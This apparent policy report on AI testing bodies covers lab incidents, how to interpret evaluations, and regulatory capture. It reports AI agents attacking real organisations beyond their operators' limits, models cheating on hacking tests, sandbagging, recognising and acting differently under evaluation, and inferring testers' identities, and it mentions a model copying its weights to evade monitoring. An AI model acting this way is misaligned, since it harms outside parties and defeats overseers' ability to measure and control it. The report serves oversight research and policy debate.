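The practices would have addressed most of what went wrong in July. A strict list of permitted connections would have kept AISI's agents away from the software project, and a live monitor might have stopped them on the first day. The agencies also advise operators to expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in a set-up. That is a better assumption than AISI's, which was that models trained to behave well would not need to be told to leave strangers alone.

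The agencies define a "control incident" as one where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. AISI's case fits the definition well. Some of the accidental attacks fit it less clearly, because the models were following instructions to attack and treated the real target as a simulated one. An operator could classify such a case as an ordinary security breach and leave out the model's reasoning, which other testers would most need to know.

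The incident practices issued by NIST, NSA and CISA are voluntary. Under them, an operator should start or resume a run only if its senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. At a company, those leaders may be under pressure to release the model. The agencies also recommend independent auditors, but do not say what should happen if the auditor and the leaders disagree. Courts may eventually give the practices some force, since National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably.

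### Do the incidents count against testing bodies?

An opponent of evaluation bodies can use these events to make a serious argument that testing adds risk. Testers remove a model's safeguards, give it hacking tools and try to elicit its most harmful behavior. This gives them a more dangerous version of the model than any customer can use. Each new body is another place where staff can make a mistake. If each tester had a 2% chance of a serious incident in a year (a figure invented for illustration), ten independent testers would have an 18% chance of at least one.

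A loss of control that threatens human survival could begin during a test, because the first system able to escape will probably be tested for that ability before it is sold. An evaluation body that fails to contain such a system could cause the loss of control it exists to prevent.

However, abolishing outside bodies would have prevented few of the incidents. Of the attacks described here, only the one at AISI came from a state laboratory. The Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI's own evaluation, and Anthropic's breaches happened in tests it had arranged with a partner. Developers would test hacking ability even if no government asked them to, and they also give unreleased models difficult tasks during training.

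AISI's case is hard to explain as a stunt to advertise how powerful the models are, though Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were one. The institute sells no models, published an account of its own mistakes, and named a platform, GitHub, that confirmed the agents had broken its rules.

Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, drew the opposite conclusion and argued that AISI exists to find such new behaviour. He is responsible for defending the institute, and his argument is only partly right. AISI designed the test to measure hacking skill, and a general security alert, not the test itself, revealed the deception. The simulation in September produced similar evidence without involving strangers. But AISI probably would not have known to build that simulation without first seeing the behaviour, and it disclosed the incident in enough detail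 for other testers to learn from it.

The harder disagreement is about realism. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may underestimate them. Zero Energy produced striking results offline, but it could not measure how well a model breaks into the network from outside. Mathur reports that AISI will test this in the next version by starting some runs outside the simulated network. A better simulation can therefore supply much of the missing realism, and the case for connecting a model to the real internet weakens as models become able to do more damage there.

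The incidents are a good reason to limit who may run full-strength models and under what conditions. A law that gives a state laboratory access to unreleased systems could also require an independent check of the laboratory's containment before each new generation of tests. AISI says it intends to work with METR on an outside review of its incident, which would be a first step. A laboratory that cannot yet contain a model safely could test it in the developer's facilities, if those are more secure, or wait until its own are ready.

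## Reading a test result and deciding who must act on it

Once a laboratory has run a test safely, someone has to interpret the result. A success and a failure are not equally informative, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Someone must then decide whether to delay a release, restrict access or add safeguards. So far, the developer has nearly always made that decision.

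### Why a failure proves less than a success

A failed attempt at a task is weaker evidence than a success, because the model might have succeeded with a stronger set-up. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that a success sets a lower bound on a model's ability, but failures never set an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to know whether they have brought out the model's best performance.

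A test can understate what a model can do if the model isn't given good software tools. In a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common flaw in which a program writes more data than a block of memory can hold. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better tools. It then exploited 71% of the flaws with one attempt at each, about 14 times the original rate, and 100% with several attempts.

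A model can also learn a missing skill during a task from the material it is working with. So even if it narrowly fails each step of an attack when tested separately, testers can't be sure it would fail at the whole attack.

How thoroughly testers must bring out a model's abilities depends on the danger. To rule out misuse, they only have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. They have some advantages, such as being able to use versions without safeguards and train the model further on dangerous tasks, but attackers can do the same if the weights leak or the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not a hostile state, whose abilities are secret. For loss of control, outdoing attackers isn't enough, because a misaligned system might use abilities that no human has managed to bring out.

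Since 2024, AISI has found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, so a high score proves an ability only after someone has checked how the model got it.

A model might also sandbag, or deliberately do badly in a test to hide an ability. In 2025 AISI tested ways to detect this. A red team prepared five models, training some of them to hide their abilities, and a blue team could not reliably identify which ones. Training a model on a single correct example brought out hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so a jump in performance did not prove sandbagging.

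That is fairly good news for a tester who only wants to know what a model can do, because the training works whether or not the model was sandbagging. But the tester needs a correct example to train on, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody has one for abilities beyond those of human experts, such as finding an unknown type of security flaw.

### How much reassurance a pass should give

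A minister can use Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how likely a system that passes a test is to have a dangerous ability. Suppose the minister thinks there is a 20% chance that a system has the ability before it is tested. The test detects the ability in 80% of the systems that have it and gives a false alarm for 5% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 have the ability, and 40 of them pass. Of the 800 without it, 760 pass. That makes 800 passes in total, 40 of them by systems with the ability, so the minister should think that a system that passes has a 5% chance of having it.

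Suppose that some dangerous systems recognise the test and hold back, so the test detects only 40% of the dangerous ones. Then 120 dangerous systems and 760 harmless ones pass, and the chance that a passing system is dangerous is about 14%. If every dangerous system held back, the figure would be almost 21%, slightly higher than before the test, because only harmless systems would ever fail.

The answer also depends on what someone believed beforehand.

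| Chance of danger before the test | After a pass, if the test detects 80% | After a pass, if it detects 40% | After a fail, if it detects 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 25% |
| 20% | 5% | 14% | 80% |
| 50% | 17% | 39% | 94% |

People who disagreed before a test will usually still disagree after it. A pessimist who sees a system pass the weaker test should be more worried (39%) than a sceptic who sees one fail the stronger test (25%).

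Repeating a test helps only if its mistakes are independent. In the minister's case, a pass on another test with the same error rates would cut the 5% to about 1%. But if the systems that wrongly passed one test also pass the other, it stays at about 5%. Evaluation awareness could easily cause such repeated mistakes.

Whether 5% is low enough depends on the stakes. If a delay would cost £1 billion and releasing a dangerous system would cost £15 billion, release is worth the risk only when the chance that the system is dangerous is below about 7%. Only a pass on the stronger test would justify release in this case. Testers seldom know how many dangerous systems their tests miss. To measure this, they need systems whose hidden abilities they already know about, like the ones AISI's red team supplied.

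### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness may increase during training. In an experimental OpenAI run in 2025, the share of cases in which a model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year, the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of transcripts. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show which model was more aware. They could also miss cases in which a model recognised a test without mentioning it.

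Early in 2026, Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model said so often that it was being tested that Apollo thought the results could provide little evidence about the model's alignment without much more work.

Testers can accidentally reveal who they are to the system they are testing. In April 2026 AISI reported on an agent it had placed in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Despite precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

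A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some cases, which suggests that its ordinary test results made it look slightly better behaved than it was. A harmful action in an obviously artificial test could also overstate the danger, because a model that believes nothing is real may do things it would otherwise avoid. In several of the 2026 incidents, models attacked real organisations because they took them for part of a simulation.

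Some testers set up honeypots, situations in which a model could apparently do harm without anyone noticing. Barnett and Thiergart note that a sophisticated system might recognise the test, so the result is informative mainly when a model attempts the harm.

### Three figures for one model

Testers can also disagree about how capable a model is even when it hides nothing. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2026, METR published three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider the figures robust.

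Scoring rules alone can produce large differences in test results. Suppose a model honestly completes 45 of 100 tasks and cheats on another 20. Its success rate is 45% if cheating counts as failure, 56% if testers leave those tasks out, and 65% if cheating counts as success. A regulation that takes effect when a model completes half the tasks would apply under the last two rules but not the first.

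Publishing several figures is more honest than choosing one, but it makes a decision-maker's job harder because a developer could cite the lowest figure and a critic the highest. If a figure will trigger a legal duty, the scoring rule needs to be settled before anyone knows the result.

### Thresholds and safety cases

A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer or authority has said it will act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends defining thresholds in pairs, one for how dangerous a model is and one for how well the safeguards work. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can complete an expert-level attack on a company network, its filters will stop 99% of attempts to get help with such attacks. If the filters fell short, the developer would pause development or release until it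 had fixed them.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For frontier systems, the argument usually takes one or more of these forms:

- **Inability:** the model cannot do the harm.
- **Control:** safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model could do it.
- **Alignment:** the model is unlikely to try.

A model's failure at dangerous tasks is only weak evidence for an inability argument (that the model can't cause serious harm), and success rules the argument out. The developer then needs a control argument (that safeguards would prevent the harm), which outsiders can check by attacking the safeguards. If the model might be able to defeat its safeguards, the developer can only make an alignment argument (that the model wouldn't try to cause harm). The evidence for this argument is the weakest, because a model that behaves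 well in tests may not behave well outside them.

Barnett and Thiergart of MIRI object in particular to how developers use thresholds to anticipate dangerous abilities. The frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have relied on spotting precursors, weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. The gap between the two, called a "safety buffer", is meant to give the developer time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart argue that the buffer fails if a model crosses it between rounds of tests, or if both abilities appear together. A misaligned model could also cause a catastrophe during training or internal use, before anyone runs the final tests, for instance by copying its weights to an unmonitored server.

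AISI's measurements show how quickly the time between a warning and a dangerous capability can shrink. In December 2025 the institute estimated that the length of some hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling about every eight months. By February the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. If a developer sets its warning threshold at a task a quarter as long as the one it considers dangerous, a model that reaches the threshold has two doublings to go, which would take about 16 months at the older rate and less than 10 at the newer one.

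Thresholds still have some use. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a test can show the latest point at which someone must act. They object to treating the absence of a warning as permission to continue.

### What developers have promised

Twelve developers published safety frameworks following the Seoul summit in 2024. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored these documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A developer that adopted all the best practices found across the 12 documents would score 51%, so most could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

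| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

No developer scored above 28% on the part that should connect a test result to a decision, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" that have no defined measure. Most developers also use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, and don't make clear who makes the final decision. For loss of control, they mostly describe research they hope to do rather than safeguards they will use.

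These scores measure what companies wrote, not what they do. A careful developer with a vague document would score badly, while another could score well with a detailed document and then ignore it. A company that doesn't yet know what its models will do may reasonably stay vague to avoid committing itself to the wrong response, but then outsiders can't tell whether it has kept its word.

In February 2026, Anthropic, which had the best score, removed one of its firmest promises, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the revised policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The change is defensible given the pressure from rivals, but the promise no longer applies in a close race, when that pressure is greatest.

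In November Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model until January. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by then. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called this a higher standard of safety and not a response to an incident. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones, and has paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not obviously object to the delay. But Anthropic set the standard itself and will decide in January whether it has met it.

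### OpenAI's two decisions about Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after rating it Critical for hacking, the highest level in its safety policy. Only a small group of testers was to get the full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI was in effect relying on a control argument, since it had accepted that the model could do great damage without safeguards. The British government told LBC that AISI had tested Astra before its public release (*PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*), but OpenAI did not need AISI's approval.

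On 28 September, news came that OpenAI had halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* notes that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns.

Releasing a model that has reached the highest danger level but holding back its successor makes sense if the two are dangerous for different reasons. Filters can stop a customer from misusing a model's hacking skills, but they help less against an agent that goes beyond its instructions while doing ordinary work. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a developer's own tests can stop a release.

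### Has an outside finding stopped a release?

No evaluation body's finding is publicly known to have stopped or delayed the launch of a frontier system. A developer fixed the biological-weapons weaknesses that AISI found, but nothing published suggests that this delayed the launch. Officials asked for the staged release of GPT-5.6 before they had found any fault, so it wasn't a response to a finding.

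The nearest case involved a model that was already on sale. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both for everyone. The order came after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and the model identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them.

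Anthropic said that before release it had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards with the US government, the British institute and others, and that nobody had found a way to bypass them completely. Amazon's method was much narrower than a complete bypass, so it does not contradict those results. But it illustrates that testers who fail to find one kind of weakness have learned little about other kinds.

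Fable 5 returned after about two weeks with a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also rejected more harmless programming requests. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, the investigation found that several less capable models could spot the same flaws. Even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the code. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 removed very little danger, and officials could have learned this by trying the same requests on other models before issuing the order.

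The American centre tested both the original safeguards and the new ones before the model returned. This is the closest an evaluation body has come to acting as a gatekeeper. But as Jacobs points out in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*, the finding came from Amazon, which had invested $13 billion in Anthropic. The power to act came from export controls unrelated to the centre.

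Anthropic delayed training a few weeks after METR reviewed its internal data, but the review may not have prompted the delay. METR estimated that the company's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and its researchers thought AI's help in developing the models explained much of the speedup. Amodei had been calling for a slowdown since September, and WSOC-TV did not report that he credited METR's review with the decision.

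### Deciding in advance who must act

Jacobs reports that a new executive order asks companies to give the American government access to models 30 days before release. That is long enough to run existing tests, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically solved AISI's hardest range in under a day, but far too short to develop new ones, as that range took five months to build. Early access also doesn't settle what officials should do if they find a problem in the last week before release.

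Amodei now wants the law to settle who must act on a test result. Under the framework he published on 30 November, companies would assess the risks before they trained a frontier model or used it internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would carry out compulsory tests. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that a regulator could block internal training and use, as well as release, if it judged the risks unacceptable. This would answer MIRI's objection that tests before release may come too late, although the regulator would still rely on tests that can miss a dangerous ability.

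Crossing a threshold could lead to something milder than a ban. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes that the government work out in advance at what point automated AI research would pose severe risks. Companies that passed that point would get government incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues are not certain that slowing AI down would do more good than harm, so they favour preparations that would do little harm if the danger never appears. Their approach would suit the kind of evidence that tests provide, because a false alarm would do much less harm than it would under a ban. Incentives would be a weak response, however, to clear evidence that a particular system was about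 to escape control.

### AISI's letter to the prime minister

In late November 2026, AISI's directors reported the institute's findings directly to Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, in a letter that the government published the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham quoted the letter's main conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The directors believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they wrote that they "remain highly uncertain".

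They also wrote that recursive self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

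AISI had been more reserved a year earlier, when the UK government said that the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* was not meant to make policy recommendations. Some of the report's evidence was encouraging. Between two generations of models, the time AISI's staff needed to find a general way around the safeguards rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a fortyfold increase.

The letter's claim is therefore a forecast about which of two trends will move faster, and AISI can measure one much better than the other. The faster growth in hacking ability is a measured result. Safeguards against misuse have improved too, but they are only part of what people would need to control a system that pursued its own aims. The House of Lords Library notes that experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk. The sentence Burnham quoted is compatible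 with that disagreement, since "could" covers anything from a small chance to a large one.

#### What Burnham did next

Burnham told the committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's help to other countries and to companies that want independent tests. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that the recent Budget had put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Much of that money is for defending against attacks. Officials received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and Burnham said AI tools had enabled a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

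Burnham's main proposal is a "Manchester Compact", which he wants the G20 group of large economies to agree when Britain hosts its leaders on 27 and 28 November 2027. It would rest on four principles:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

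AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting in Miami. The timing matters because the summit is a year away, and if the length of hacking tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will grow more than fivefold by then. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit. He may struggle to persuade the United States, since President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

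The domestic measures Downing Street listed do not include a legal right for AISI to examine models. Burnham asked companies to be transparent, but the Financial Times had reported in September that Anthropic withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC. The government said the two still worked closely together. After the Hugging Face attack, a committee asked ministers, in a letter on the UK Parliament website, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. That would give the independent experts in Burnham's plan something to check, but his four principles do not specify who must act, or how quickly, if those experts find that a developer is not managing a risk.

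## Checking whether the body is captured

Burnham's plan relies on independent experts, but experts can be formally independent and still serve the companies they check. Regulatory capture occurs when an oversight body comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, or of another narrow group. Critics have accused AI evaluation bodies of serving large developers, donors who worry about extinction, and governments. Each accusation needs its own evidence, and several of the accusers stand to gain if believed.

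### What capture means and how to prove it

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation, because a government can keep out new competitors, hold back rival products, fix prices or pay subsidies. Companies tend to win these favours because the gains go to a few of them and the costs are spread over millions of people. If a rule cost each of 340 million Americans $1 a year and brought five companies $60 million each, each company would have good reason to hire lobbyists, but hardly any citizen would bother to fight it. Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks took business from railways mainly on short journeys, and states where railways carried goods over shorter distances tended to have stricter limits.

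Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought that scholars diagnosed capture too easily. They argued that a critic has to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended this and brought it about. AISI and a developer may both conclude that a model is safe to release because it is safe, so their agreement alone does not show capture. It would be better evidence if officials softened a finding after the developer complained, or if they issued a series of lenient reports on models that later caused harm.

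Carpenter and Moss also distinguished strong capture, where the public would be better off without the body, from weak capture, where the body still does some good. Strong capture is a reason to close the body. But a body that catches fewer dangerous systems because developers put pressure on it may still catch enough to be worth keeping, so weak capture is a reason to repair it.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names several features of AI that make capture more likely: fast innovation, the industry's advantage in knowledge and the concentration of resources in a few companies. Officials who know they lack expertise ask for help from people who have it, many of whom work for the companies the officials want to regulate.

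### How companies influence AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, listed 15 ways companies can influence policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with policy experts, most of them American, and asked which of these mattered in AI. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that identified it |
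|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer officials towards certain problems, measures and solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials, often in private meetings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers whose work suits them | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
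| Media capture | Influence journalists and what they publish | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money to campaigns or favours to officials | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the work of regulators or standards committees | 1 |
| Information overload | Send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

The counts show which channels the experts considered important, not how much each one changed policy. Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy was captured. They mainly feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. One of the three doubted that developers wanted this yet, because their products were not commercially successful, a reason that is much weaker now.

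Agenda-setting is probably the greatest danger for an evaluation body, because it can happen without dishonesty. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies treat demographic diversity in AI-generated pictures as the main measure of ethics, although it covers only a small part of the harm. A testing body that took its tests and thresholds from developers could make the same mistake with dangerous abilities. Its staff could run every test honestly and still miss the risks that developers had left out.

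*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a newer study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, examined news coverage of major AI events. It identified 27 patterns of corporate influence and compared the methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are a reasonable source for a list of methods, but they are poor evidence of how often each one works, because journalists seldom see private meetings and have little to report when lobbying fails.

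### Does talk of extinction protect the largest companies?

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, said in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture regulation. In 2026 David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, called OpenAI and Anthropic a "duopoly" that wanted to eliminate open-source competition, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. He was attacking proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and those proposals have little to do with testing.

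The critics are right that a fixed compliance cost burdens small companies more than large ones. If following a rule costs $5 million a year, a company with $40 billion in revenue pays about 0.01% of it, while a company with $50 million pays 10%. Sam Altman also gave the critics some evidence in May 2023, when he told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. But California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, for which $5 million is less than 1%.

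The companies' record in California does not fit the charge well. The Signal (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI lobbied heavily against SB 1047, although the bill would have created an oversight board. Anthropic was more favourable after legislators amended it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for SB 813 and AB 1405, the bills on private auditors, is more ambiguous evidence. A register of auditors would do little to keep out competitors, but the protection from lawsuits in the original SB 813 would have benefited large companies most, because they have the most to lose in court.

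This pattern suggests that developers like rules close to what they already do and oppose those that would force them to change. A former congressional staffer gave Wei and colleagues a similar explanation, that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law so that competitors must match them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that technology companies have seldom lobbied for new regulatory barriers in recent decades. Its broader argument against a central regulator is that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies could all lose business to AI and might also try to influence the regulator.

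The Trump administration's planned review of new models would also burden the companies that supposedly benefit. Officials planned to apply it only to closed models, whose developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Developers of open-weight models would avoid the delay before release.

Accusations of capture can serve an industry as well. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives that name to the tactic of warning about capture in order to prevent regulation. When Ng and LeCun made their accusations, Ng was investing in AI companies and LeCun worked for a leading publisher of open-weight models. An interest in the outcome does not make a claim false, whether the claim is their accusation or Altman's warning of danger.

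The charge is therefore somewhat persuasive against licences and bans on open-weight models, which would keep competitors out of the market. It is much less persuasive against a laboratory that tests the most capable systems and publishes its findings, because this mostly burdens and embarrasses the leading companies.

### Do evaluators depend too much on the companies they test?

#### Access

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the British government early access to their models. The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* warned the same year that without a legal framework the companies could influence how Britain approached safety. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister later told Parliament that AISI "is very well respected by developers" and added, "That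 is why it has early access". If AISI has access because developers respect it, it could lose that access by annoying them.

Even a small chance of losing access could affect a tester's judgement. Suppose a testing laboratory expects to test five more models from a developer, and thinks that publishing a harsh finding carries a 20% chance of losing all of them. By publishing, it would lose one future test on average (0.2 × 5). Even without bribes or threats, honest staff might tone down a minor finding so that they can catch a major one later, and the public would learn less.

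Outsiders would struggle to detect this kind of restraint. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether AISI had received models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. The government replied that it gives no "running commentary" on which models are being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If AISI publishes nothing about a model, it may have found no fault, agreed to stay silent or never seen the model.

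AISI's publications do not read like the work of a captured body. Its 2025 trends report found that its staff could get around the safeguards of every system they tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. In 2026 AISI named the Anthropic and OpenAI models that had acted against real people during its own test. Soon afterwards, Anthropic withheld its next Mythos model from the institute. Nobody has published evidence that this was a punishment, and Anthropic told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

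#### Money and staff

METR relies on donations and has said it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although they have given it free model access and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR would still lose much of its influence if the leading companies stopped cooperating. Apollo Research has combined grants with paid work for developers. An evaluator that charges fees has a further reason to avoid upsetting a client, especially if a few clients provide most of its income.

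Staff also move between evaluators and developers. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at OpenAI and then Google DeepMind before joining the institute. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Paul Christiano left OpenAI, later led safety work at the American institute, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026. Sunak became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025, and said he would give the money to charity.

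These moves are evidence of close relationships, but it is unclear which way they bias the work. Irving, for example, has put the chance of extinction at about 50%, an estimate his former employers are unlikely to welcome. Staff have a stronger incentive to please a future employer than a past one. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI pays less than the private sector. An engineer there might therefore hesitate to criticise a company that could offer a large rise.

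A ban on hiring former company staff would exclude many of the people who know how frontier systems work. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that most credible leaders in AI policy have ties to industry or would later seek a job there. Wei and colleagues recommend better pay for regulators and reviews of conflicts of interest. A testing laboratory could also keep employees from testing a company's systems if they recently worked there, own its shares or are applying for a job there.

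### Do effective altruists control the agenda?

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and many of its members prioritise preventing extinction. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. A month earlier, Politico had reported on the influence of people with similar concerns on Sunak's AI plans. Critics feared that a few wealthy donors were turning officials' attention from present harms towards speculative ones, and that this might suit the leading AI companies.

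Defenders of the Horizon fellowships answered that the host offices choose the fellows and direct their work. Congress and federal agencies also had few technical staff, so without such programmes they might have relied even more on company lobbyists. This defence addresses the suspicion that donors give fellows orders, but not the concern that donors decide which kinds of expertise are cheap and plentiful in government. An expert told Wei and colleagues that some government roles have no public funding, or exist only because a third party pays for them.

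The donors also had links with the companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Money from this network is therefore not fully independent of the industry, though these links do not prove that the funder wanted to help Anthropic commercially. An evaluator that accepts this money while testing Anthropic should disclose the connection.

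AISI is a weak example of this kind of capture, because taxpayers fund it and ministers set its priorities. When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it, he said that its staff were "not looking into freedom of speech" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). AISI's work on hacking and biological weapons would be useful even to people who think extinction from AI is impossible. The charge is more relevant to METR and other charities, whose research agendas could depend on a few like-minded donors. They could reduce the danger by publishing their donors' names and limiting the share of income that comes from any one donor.

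A donor's motive is weak evidence of whether a test is sound. If METR finds that an agent cheats, another laboratory can repeat the test. The choice of what to test is much harder to check, because studies that go unfunded produce no results.

### Do governments control the bodies?

A public body should answer to elected politicians, so political control alone is not capture. The danger is that a government will hide findings that embarrass it, favour companies it likes or use access to models to bargain. In September 2026 the British institute learned that its work could depend on a foreign government as well as its own.

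#### How AISI lost its access and got it back

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to a limited set of approved partners. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the company did not give the model to AISI, which had never before been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American companies. Henry de Zoete, an AISI director, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models.

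On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The news was awkward for Burnham, who had spent that week in New York promoting AISI as a leader in international AI safety.

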